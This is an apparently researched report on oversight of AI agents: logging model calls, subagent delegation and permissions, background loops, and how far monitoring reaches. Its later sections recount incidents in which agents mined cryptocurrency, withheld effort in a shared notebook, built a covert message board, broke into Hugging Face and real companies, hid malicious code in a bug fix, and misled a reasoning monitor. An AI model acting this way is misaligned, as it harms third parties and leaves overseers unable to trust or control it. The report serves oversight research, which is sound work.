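Someone who reads the program's code in the log can learn that it calls a model and with what instructions, but not what the model answered, how many calls failed and had to be repeated, or whether the program ran again later. If the agent ran a program that already existed, or installed one from the internet, the log may contain only the program's name, and the command could look the same as one that involves no model.

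Other records can show these calls if the deployer sets them up beforehand:

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | The text and token counts of every model call sent through the gateway | Calls that go straight to a provider; models running on the same machine |
| Separate API key for programs | How much the programs used, apart from the harness | The text of the calls, unless the provider or a gateway stores it; calls made with another key |
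| Process records | Which command started the program, when it ran and, with network logging, which services it contacted | The text of the calls, because the connection is encrypted |

A gateway is a server that passes requests between the deployer's software and the model provider. *Claude Code sends 33k tokens before reading the prompt; OpenCode sends 7k* describes a small study that logged all requests from two coding agents at this point, along with the token counts that Anthropic returned. The figures in the title are for text that the harness adds before the user's prompt. A deployer could log calls from agent-written programs in the same way, but only if the programs use the gateway. To make sure they do, the deployer can block direct connections to model providers and give programs keys that work only through the gateway.

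Using a separate API key is simpler. If the harness has one key and the programs it starts have another, the provider's usage report shows the usage for each key. But a program usually inherits the settings of the process that started it, often including an API key. Unless the deployer replaces that key, the program's calls may be counted as the harness's.

The operating system's process records connect the calls to the agent. In the complaints example, they could show that the harness started the program at 14:02 and that the program contacted a model provider for the next ten minutes. Usage on the separate key would show 4,000 calls in that period, and the gateway log would contain the complaints and the answers. Without the gateway log, an auditor would know that a large job had run but not what the model wrote. Process records are the most useful of the three if the program runs a model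 on the same machine, which requires neither a gateway nor a key.

Providers can supply records too. On October 14, 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces for calls through its main API, its programming kits and the agents it hosts. A trace is a nested record of operations that shows which one started which. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that developers can send these traces to the monitoring tools they already use, though the feature is still in public beta. A program that calls Claude through the API could therefore leave a trace even if the harness recorded nothing about the call. The trace and the harness's record of the session would need a shared identifier to show which session ran the program. The feature also wouldn't cover calls to another company's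 model.

Provider records can also be used to check client software. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, used OpenAI's logs to compare what models had requested with what four client programs did. The clients could hide the details of tool calls from the user, but the logs contained the full requests and responses. In one mismatch, the model requested a deleted tool that remained only in the conversation history, and the clients still tried to run it.

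If another company runs a tool server on its own machines, the deployer's gateway and process records would show the request to the server and the answer. Any model calls in between would appear only in the records of the server's operator or the operator's model provider.

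## Subagents and background loops

A subagent's model calls usually leave a record that the deployer can reach, while a call made inside an outside tool server may not. Claude Code, for example, saves a transcript of each subagent on the user's machine. But one request can produce dozens of these transcripts, and the user may read only the lead agent's final answer, so most of this computation is recorded but not read.

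### How one agent delegates to another

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Find out why checkout is slow and fix it, but leave the payments code alone this week." The agent that receives this message is the lead. Rijo (2026), in *Subagent*, breaks delegation into five steps, which here might go as follows:

1. The lead decides that finding the slow database queries is a self-contained job.
2. It calls a delegation tool with a written instruction, such as "Find the slowest queries in checkout and speed them up."
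3. The subagent works through its own agent loop, reading files and running commands.
4. The subagent returns a short report.
5. The lead combines the report with its other results and carries on.

The subagent starts with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it receives its own system prompt, the lead's instruction, the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the code's state. It doesn't receive the user's conversation or the files that the lead has already read. Two built-in types, Explore and Plan, also start without the instruction files, which makes them faster and cheaper.

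In the example, the lead's instruction leaves out the restriction on the payments code, so the subagent doesn't receive it. If the user had written the restriction in the project's instruction files, most subagents would have received it. Asking for a subagent by name doesn't help, because the user's message still goes to the lead, which writes the subagent's instruction.

Claude Code also has a kind of subagent called a fork, which inherits the entire conversation, including the user's exact words. By default, the lead can start one on its own. The fork's tool calls don't appear in the parent conversation, which receives only the final result.

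OpenAI's toolkit for building agents offers a different arrangement called a handoff. According to Rijo, the first agent passes the whole conversation to a specialist, which then becomes the active agent. The user may then be talking to a different agent from the one that received the request.

### Inherited permissions

By default, a Claude Code subagent uses the main conversation's permission mode. Its definition can set a different mode, but the harness ignores that setting if the main conversation skips permission prompts, accepts file edits automatically or uses the approval classifier. For example, a "reviewer" subagent set to read-only mode can still edit files if the main conversation accepts edits automatically. To prevent this, the user has to remove the subagent's editing tools and probably its command-line access, since commands can also change files.

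When a background subagent needs permission for an action, the request appears in the user's main session, labeled with the subagent's name. The user can approve that one action or choose an answer that lasts for the rest of the session. A lasting answer covers the whole session, including the main conversation, so a hurried reply to a subagent that runs tests could give the lead agent new permissions too.

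Subagents other than forks don't get the tool for asking the user questions. If one of them isn't sure whether "checkout" includes the payment form, it must either guess or raise the question in its report.

Anthropic also limits what a subagent's report can authorise. The harness labels each report as subagent output and tells the lead that instructions or claims of approval in it don't carry the user's authority. This matters because the subagent may have read web pages that no person has checked. The harness also marks text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, but it doesn't judge whether the text is malicious. If the approval classifier is on, it reviews the subagent's work and final report before the lead receives them.

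### What the report leaves out

Rijo gives a hypothetical example in which a lead agent has to check 40 advertising campaigns with 300,000 tokens of data. It starts four subagents, each of which reads about 75,000 tokens and returns a 500-word finding. The lead agent therefore receives about 2,000 words, or less than 1% of the data by length, and then condenses them again for the user.

Failed attempts and doubts are easily lost between the subagent and the user. In the checkout example, the subagent might try two changes that make things worse, then add a cache that speeds up the page but occasionally shows an old price. Its report might mention the old prices in the last sentence, and the lead might leave that out and tell the user only that checkout is 40% faster.

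Agents sometimes fail to pass on decisive facts, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring or investment. The facts they all shared supported the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were spread among individual agents. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents discussed the choice as equals, so these figures don't directly measure how much a subagent's report omits.

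The harness marks a subagent's report to the lead as partial if the subagent reached its turn limit, and adds a warning if the subagent had to switch models. The user learns of these problems only if the lead reports them or the user opens the transcript.

A subagent's transcript contains its failed attempts, but not the raw reasoning that the provider withholds. Claude Code stores each transcript in a separate file in the session's folder, with the subagent's ID in the file name. The file name doesn't show which agent started the subagent. Most subagents return their ID to the lead agent when they finish, so an auditor can match each report to its file. Explore and Plan subagents return no ID, so an auditor may have to match their reports by time and task.

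The lead can also resume a finished subagent under the same ID, so one ID may cover several jobs. These files remain when the harness compacts the main conversation, but they are usually deleted after 30 days. A deployer who wants a longer or clearer record can attach scripts, called hooks, that run whenever a subagent starts, uses a tool or finishes.

### From one request to dozens of agents

Subagents can start subagents of their own. If a lead agent starts five subagents and each of those starts four more, there are 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 agents. The 20 at the bottom report to the five in the middle, which report to the lead agent, and the user sees one report.

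Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation by default. If every agent above the bottom layer started five others, there would be 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. By default, the harness does not start another subagent while 20 are running, but it does not limit the total over a session, so the work is spread over more time and the record is just as long.

Suppose each of the 26 agents makes 40 model calls, not counting those for status lines, and writes 150 words in each. That comes to 1,040 calls and 156,000 words, which the agents might produce within an hour. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than ten hours to read them.

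When a subagent finishes successfully, the user has little time to see it on screen. Claude Code removes it from the panel below the prompt immediately and from a separate task list after 30 seconds. The user can still open the file after that, but has to know that it exists.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger case, in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours and generated about 2 billion output tokens. One person working full time would need about 50 years to read that much ordinary prose.

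### Shared files and messages

A simple set of subagents forms a tree, which an investigator can follow from parent to child. Google's toolkit enforces this structure by allowing each agent only one parent. The record is harder to follow when agents also message one another or edit the same files. If one agent writes a wrong figure in a shared document and another uses it an hour later, an investigator may need both transcripts to explain the mistake. Agents can have many such channels. Those in the AI Village, which Kozobarich followed as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, have a group chat, email, shared documents and memory files.

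Agents can also undo each other's work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that when two agents changed the same code, each tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon its own. The company added a neutral agent to settle these conflicts. This probably saves work, but it adds more model calls and another transcript to check when a change goes missing.

In a 12-hour experiment, Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game. The 80-agent team running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 sets of changes and the one running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were merged into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. Someone who examined only the finished game would see almost nothing of the work done by Sonnet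 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

A second experiment gave three agents conflicting orders. Each had to convert the same program to a different language, and none knew about the others at the start. Agents on every model tested came to see the others as saboteurs and sabotaged them in return, sometimes with code disguised as another agent's. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An auditor who read only one agent's transcript would find what looked like a reasonable defence against an attacker, and would need all three transcripts to see that every agent was following instructions from people.

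Agents can also generate a lot of activity with little model computation. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the programs sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The programs didn't need a new model call for each request, so the system's log would be enormous while the token count might look normal.

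### Background loops

Claude Code runs subagents in the background by default, and in ordinary sessions on the user's own machine, the lead agent can't wait for one to finish unless the user changes a setting. The user asks for something, the lead starts a subagent, and the user turns to other work. When the subagent finishes, the harness automatically notifies the lead, which makes more model calls to handle the result. The lead may then start another subagent, and this cycle can repeat without another message from the user.

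A subagent can leave a command running after its turn ends. When the command finishes, the harness notifies the subagent, and this notification can trigger more model calls. A log therefore needs to record what started each turn. Otherwise, an auditor can't easily tell a user's request from a notification or a message from another agent.

*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes one night in which agents built 11 features for an iPhone app. A manager session started an agent for each feature and approved its plan. A Claude Opus reviewer and a GPT reviewer then checked each feature, and the manager merged the result. The run lasted 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time, so running time is a poor guide to how much an agent has computed.

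The night produced 34 transcripts and logs: one for the manager, 11 for the agents that built the features, and 22 for the reviewers. Blahunka gave these and the history of code changes to another agent to analyse. That agent estimated that it had assigned about 10% of the time to the wrong category. This is accurate enough for finding delays, but someone investigating a particular action would still need to check the original record.

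Timers can start agents too. Claude Code has tools for creating scheduled jobs, which members of an "agent team" get but ordinary background subagents don't. In an agent team, the lead starts and supervises separate sessions that exchange messages. But a schedule isn't a reliable record of what ran. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, part of rulestack's series about running an autonomous agent, links to an earlier post with measurements showing that scheduled jobs on GitHub ran less often than declared.

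Some agents start work in response to events, without a user's request. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the coding agent Devin can watch a Slack channel and join in without anyone tagging it, or respond to a sudden problem in a live system. Silas Alberti of Cognition, the company that makes Devin, expects 90% of agent sessions to start this way within a year or two, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast.

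Personal agents could bring this kind of operation to people who don't write software. If such an agent places an order unprompted, the user may first learn of it from the receipt.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) points out that in OpenAI's Dots, each person has an agent that works on their behalf in a space shared with teammates. The researchers used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba to simulate groups of users in four settings, doing everyday tasks such as ordering food together or sharing a budget. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. If each user could see only their own agent's record, no user could fully check how the group reached its decision.

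### How much work agents start

Few people have measured how much of their agents' work a person directly requested. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports that from November 1 to 8, 57% of one team's spending on Claude went on turns started by another agent's message, and about 20% went on turns started by people. The remaining 23% or so had some other trigger, perhaps a timer or a notification.

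These figures cover one week for a team that runs a lot of agents. The team's own agents did the analysis and measured usage in weighted tokens rather than dollars. The figures don't show how much of the work went unread, since people may have read some turns that agents started and ignored some that people started.

Half of the turns started by another agent's message had a context of about 500,000 tokens or more. A one-line message such as "the test machine is free" could require the model to process half a million tokens, although most of them might be cached and need less compute. The team has since replaced some of these messages with a lock, which gives one agent at a time access to shared machine capacity. It was too early to measure the effect.

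In November 2026, rulestack reported a single prompt that ran for 23 hours and used about 3.57 billion tokens. The 22 members of an agent team used 2.34 billion of them, an average of about 106 million each. An earlier rulestack post gave a median of 79.8 million tokens per run, with 97% read from the cache. The long run used about 45 times that median, but most of its tokens may also have been old text that the model processed again.

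Long-lived agents use so many tokens because the harness resends the conversation with every call. If each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, an agent making 250 calls processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 250) tokens, or about 63 million. Five fresh agents making 50 calls each would process about 13 million in total. They would make the same number of calls and could write just as much, so a large token total doesn't necessarily mean much new reasoning.

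A person can also give an agent substantial direction with few prompts. Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. A person who writes one careful plan and leaves the agents to carry it out may have settled the most important questions, but any misbehaviour during execution would still happen where that person had little involvement.

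### Keeping records of 1,000 agents

The Fermat experiment that Martin describes shows how a developer can build records into a large team of agents from the start. One agent led 999 helpers. No researcher steered them, but the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection was a gateway that passed on requests to the model, the shared code repository and a shared database. A program written by an agent also had to use the gateway to reach an outside model, so its calls could be logged there.

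The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. These entries help identify which agent worked on what, but the agents wrote them, so they may be incomplete or wrong. The gateway's traffic and the history of code changes don't depend on an agent describing its work accurately.

Anthropic also used a classifier to check every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor to review every action offline, including those people couldn't read themselves. Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can check the finished proof however the agents produced it. A company that asks 1,000 agents to reorganise its customer records has no such check on the result and would have to rely much more on a monitor.

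Even this arrangement depended on having enough machines. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing capacity ran out. Interrupted runs are more likely to leave gaps in the record.

### When to use fewer subagents

Subagents are useful mainly because they keep contexts short and let work run in parallel. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a large codebase. The agent may need to trace how logins work or find an existing function for formatting dates. If it does this in the main conversation, every file it reads stays there, which makes later responses slower and more expensive.

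Parallel agents can take on projects that would be slow for one agent. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler with no active human intervention. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000.

Anthropic also compared 45 cooperating agents with independent agents in a search for software vulnerabilities. The cooperating agents found 266 using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 came from parts of the code where the independent agents hadn't been told to look. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so using both approaches seems better than choosing one.

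In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research test. But Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises many companies to use fewer subagents. In comparisons across several companies' agents, a single agent that loaded instructions called "skills" when a task needed them often did better than a group of specialists, and was often cheaper and faster. One company had given its customer-service agent about a dozen specialist subagents, which made replies slower and less consistent.

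The two findings concern different tasks and models, so they can both be right. A research question may split into independent searches, whereas a customer's complaint may involve billing, delivery and a refund at once. Newer models also need less help with planning. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a long context measurably harms performance, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It warns against creating a subagent for each department just to match the company's structure.

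A single agent has two advantages for oversight. Its actions appear in one log, in order, and the user's original words stay in the conversation longer, although compaction may eventually remove them. A lead agent that delegates three well-defined searches and does the rest itself could be easier to follow than one very long session or a team of 26 agents.

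## Misbehaviour that unobserved computation could hide, and cases on record

Most of what agents do unobserved is routine, such as rereading files, running tests and writing reports that nobody opens. Review matters for the rare run in which an agent does something its user or deployer would have stopped. Five kinds of misbehaviour could go unnoticed without review, and they need very different amounts of unobserved computation.

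### What each kind of misbehaviour needs

Suppose a company leaves a coding agent to speed up its billing software overnight and tells it to stay out of the customer records.

The agent might plan against its instructions, for instance by working out how to read the customer records anyway. A complicated plan would probably appear in the model's written reasoning, though the company might not be able to read it. According to Zvi, Anthropic makes a similar argument in its August 2026 Risk Report, that a model would have to think about a catastrophic act so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. Zvi is sceptical, partly because those thoughts might look like the milder misbehaviour that developers already detect and tolerate.

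An agent might use the company's machines for another purpose, such as mining cryptocurrency. The model could write and start the program in one or two calls, and the program would then run without it. Nearly all of the computing would be ordinary processing rather than model computation, so the token count would barely change even if every processor were busy until morning.

The agent might also withhold effort, which researchers call sandbagging. If it thinks of three ways to speed up the software, tries the two easy ones and stops, the company gets a modest improvement and has no reason to suspect that more was possible. Withholding effort takes almost no unseen computation and may reduce the total amount used. Zvi expects developers to catch deliberate sandbagging over time, but is less confident about a model that merely lacks motivation. Zvi thinks this already happens to some extent.

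An agent can misreport its work in a single false sentence. If it skips two failing tests and writes "all tests pass", the log contradicts the report, but someone has to read the log to notice. The sentence would also look the same whether the agent was lying or had lost track of the skipped tests.

Running unauthorised agents needs the most computation, because each agent makes model calls for as long as it runs, and someone has to pay for those calls. Anthropic lists two forms of this among its eight routes to catastrophic harm. In a "persistent rogue internal deployment", a model keeps running on the company's systems without permission, and in self-exfiltration it copies itself out of them. Anthropic argues it would catch and stop both, but Zvi isn't convinced it could reliably stop self-exfiltration by future models.

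Experiments show that models can do several of these things. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated cases in which frontier models working as agents sabotaged code, mislabelled transcripts and assisted fraud. Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Another model generated all the tool results, so nothing real was at risk, and Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

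Cases recorded in real systems cover a narrower range. They include diverted compute, withheld effort and agents that knowingly went beyond their task, but in none of the accounts below does a model copy itself out of a company.

### Agents given away by side effects

Anthropic's Risk Report describes a case in which the computation was unrecorded. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the document, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither Anthropic's logging nor its automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the main agent started subagents with permission checks turned off. These were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs from the cluster.

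Anthropic found out from the deletions. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the logs are missing, so it can't confirm this, and no one can reconstruct what the other subagents did. If the subagent had used some spare capacity and deleted nothing, Anthropic might never have found out.

The company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

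Alibaba researchers report a case of diverted compute in *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on an agent called ROME. During the agent's reinforcement learning, a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, though it had not been prompted to do either.

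The ROME team had records of what the agent was doing, but checked them only after a system that wasn't designed to monitor agents prompted them to. The researchers regard the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Its purpose remains unclear, since mining wouldn't obviously help with a training task. They also don't say how much compute it used.

### Three days in a shared notebook

In another case from Anthropic's Risk Report, agents did less than researchers had asked. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary despite its title, describes the case in detail. Several Claude agents were looking for training data that would seem harmless to a monitor but make a model misaligned. They shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed progress through scores, datasets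 and summaries.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting harmful data past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook. Later agents read the entry and did the same.

The scores still looked normal, presumably because polished versions of old techniques scored well. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the reluctance had spread to several agents. The explanation had been in the notebook the whole time, in plain language, and the researchers could have read it.

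That makes this a mild case of quiet sandbagging. The agents told one another what they were doing, and arguably told any researcher who looked. Zvi thinks it was probably a failure of process and perhaps of trust, and questions whether Anthropic should want Claude to invent new ways of making models misaligned without hesitating to do so. Zvi still agrees that an agent that refuses should say so openly to the people it works for.

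It also counts against part of Anthropic's case that sandbagging is a low risk. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company argues that small slowdowns do no critical harm, that people would notice large ones, and that researchers stay involved and suspicious of what models produce. In this experiment a person did notice, but only because they expected the work to go at a certain speed. On a new kind of project, nobody may know what normal progress looks like. Future agents might also reach the same decision without writing it down.

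### A message board that people noticed

In the notebook case, three days passed before anyone looked. At OpenAI, people saw agents communicating in ways they weren't supposed to, and the activity continued for almost two months.

The incident began during training in May 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent couldn't access a file it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for an upload. Agents in these runs were supposed to work in isolation, but they all used the store to install software. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the store became a message board. By late May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet, partly with information from the board.

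OpenAI had several chances to see how serious this was:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
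| 4–5 July | The package store failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights | OpenAI took the store offline, closed known routes and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the store's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs, and the next day connected them to a break-in at Hugging Face |

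When OpenAI rebuilt the store in July, it accidentally cleared the message board. By 8 July, agents had built another. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. Over the next five days, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded private code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that they also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account on a service that OpenAI didn't name.

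Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists as a main finding that OpenAI didn't know of the breach until a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had announced an attack on its systems.

Most of this was visible in the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the use of a leaked credential "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead to get the solution. Another noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, meaning work for the group rather than its own task. OpenAI later ran a monitor over the reasoning from a training run that helped produce the model, and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. The monitor had the benefit of hindsight, since OpenAI had improved it at finding exactly this behaviour,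 but a good part of the warning was in text that OpenAI already had.

The agents also used compute for purposes other than the assigned one. OpenAI had given each run its own task and resources, but the agents pooled work and computing power across runs. Some looked for credentials, others for security flaws, and others coordinated. A reviewer who followed the links from each run to its subagents would have missed the connection, because the runs had no common parent and were linked through files and folder names in the package store.

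It is unclear why the observations in May and June didn't reach people who would have acted on them, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing this. The independent investigation doesn't cover most of that period. In a report on the incident, METR (2026) explains that two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine.

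### Evaluation runs that reached the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which this could have happened. On 30 July it disclosed the three incidents of unauthorised access mentioned earlier, all in tests built by Irregular, an outside partner.

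The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a secret piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The most serious incident in Anthropic's later, longer assessment involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in the public repository for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped once it identified them as real.

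Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, all of it recorded. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and nobody had noticed anything wrong.

The first search, which relied on an AI agent to look through the transcripts, also missed an incident because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and learned that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January, about seven months earlier.

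Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that there were no more break-ins of this kind in the transcripts Anthropic kept. The search provides little evidence about sandbagging or misreporting, which don't require an internet address.

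Some facts are still not public. The office of US Representative Casar published a follow-up letter listing questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered, including what period and which types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

The models' beliefs are harder to establish. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation because it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about itself. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased in favour of continuing,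 though it found no single cause in training. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate independently.

### Whether watching actions is enough

An agent has to call a tool to delete a job or publish a software package, and the harness can log or block the call. On one view, hidden reasoning therefore matters little, because an overseer who controls the tools will see every harmful act.

The cases support this argument. Deletions, strange network traffic and a server failure alerted people to misbehaviour when no one was reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents and found that those that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the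 reasoning misled it into treating the environment as simulated and the activity as harmless.

But the argument holds only if someone records the actions and can recognise the harmful ones. At Anthropic, the subagent that deleted the jobs acted through a tool, but on a path that nobody was logging. The OpenAI agents sent their first messages by writing files to a package store that they had permission to use. Writing a file is an ordinary action, and only the contents and purpose of these files made it a problem.

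Agents can also hide something harmful inside an ordinary action. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a set of tests, and ai.rud.is reports that 10 of 122 runs involved unsanctioned action against real targets. In the most serious run, an agent submitted a genuine bug fix to an open-source project with malicious code hidden in it, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. A log entry reading "submitted a bug fix" would have been accurate but would have left out the malicious code.

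Withheld effort is even harder to detect, because there is no harmful action to find. In the notebook case, every dataset the agents submitted was normal work. But the agents had given up searching for new techniques, and their reasoning and notes were the only direct evidence that they had done so on purpose.

By the time an action looks alarming, it may already have done its damage. But before the worst of the break-in, OpenAI's agents discussed whether they were exceeding their task, and someone reading along could have intervened then.

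Watching actions therefore works best when the dangerous actions are few and distinctive and all go through a point where a monitor can stop them, as when an agent can reach the internet only through one gateway. A research agent that spends a week on an open-ended problem doesn't meet these conditions, and its overseer will learn much more from its reasoning than from its actions.

### Error, zeal and missing records

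None of these cases is good evidence of a model secretly working towards a goal of its own. The jobs appear to have been deleted by mistake. The reluctant agents left a written explanation. Anthropic found that in the four internet incidents Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, did not coordinate with other agents and pursued no goal beyond the exercise. In some of the runs it tried to stop the task.

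OpenAI's agents coordinated mostly because they were trying too hard to pass their tests. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra days of hacking could not have improved their scores.

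This is less comforting than it may seem, because Anthropic's threat model covers intentional harm and explicitly excludes honest mistakes. Zvi objects that most of what went wrong at OpenAI was incidental harm, including harm to the training process itself. A company whose servers an agent has broken into may not care much whether the agent was malicious or only determined to pass a test.

The recorded cases are also a biased sample. Agents that crash a server or delete other people's work get caught, but an agent that quietly did slightly worse research would probably not be recorded. This bias is a reason to be careful about concluding that quiet misbehaviour is rare, but it isn't evidence that such misbehaviour is common.

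A lack of alerts from a monitor can mislead in the same way. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on traffic from outside contractors who were giving feedback on its models. It also disabled the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. The traffic came to about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it was able to review them later using a model, and found no concerning misuse.

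Kept transcripts also helped change Anthropic's explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour, which it had first described as close to an honest mistake, because researchers could rerun the model from the transcript. They can't do that for the subagent that deleted the jobs, because there is no transcript. Anthropic's belief that the subagent made a mistake may well be right, but researchers can't test it this way.

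## How much developers record and review

Nobody was reading Mythos 5's transcript when the model entered a real company's database. A person can object to what an agent does only if the software records the action, a monitor reads that part of the record and flags it, and someone reviews the flagged action and judges it correctly.

Logging, monitoring and human review each have their own coverage rate, and a high rate at one step is little evidence of a high rate at the next. Suppose a company logs 99.9% of its agents' actions, and a monitor checks the whole log and flags 80% of the harmful actions in it. Staff have time to open half of the flags, and they judge 90% of those correctly. The chance that someone sees a harmful action and recognises it as harmful is then 0.999 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 36%. Opening every flag would double that chance, while logging the remaining 0.1% of actions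 would barely change it.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its staff's coding agents for signs of misalignment. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and raw reasoning. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, and OpenAI was working to cover it too.

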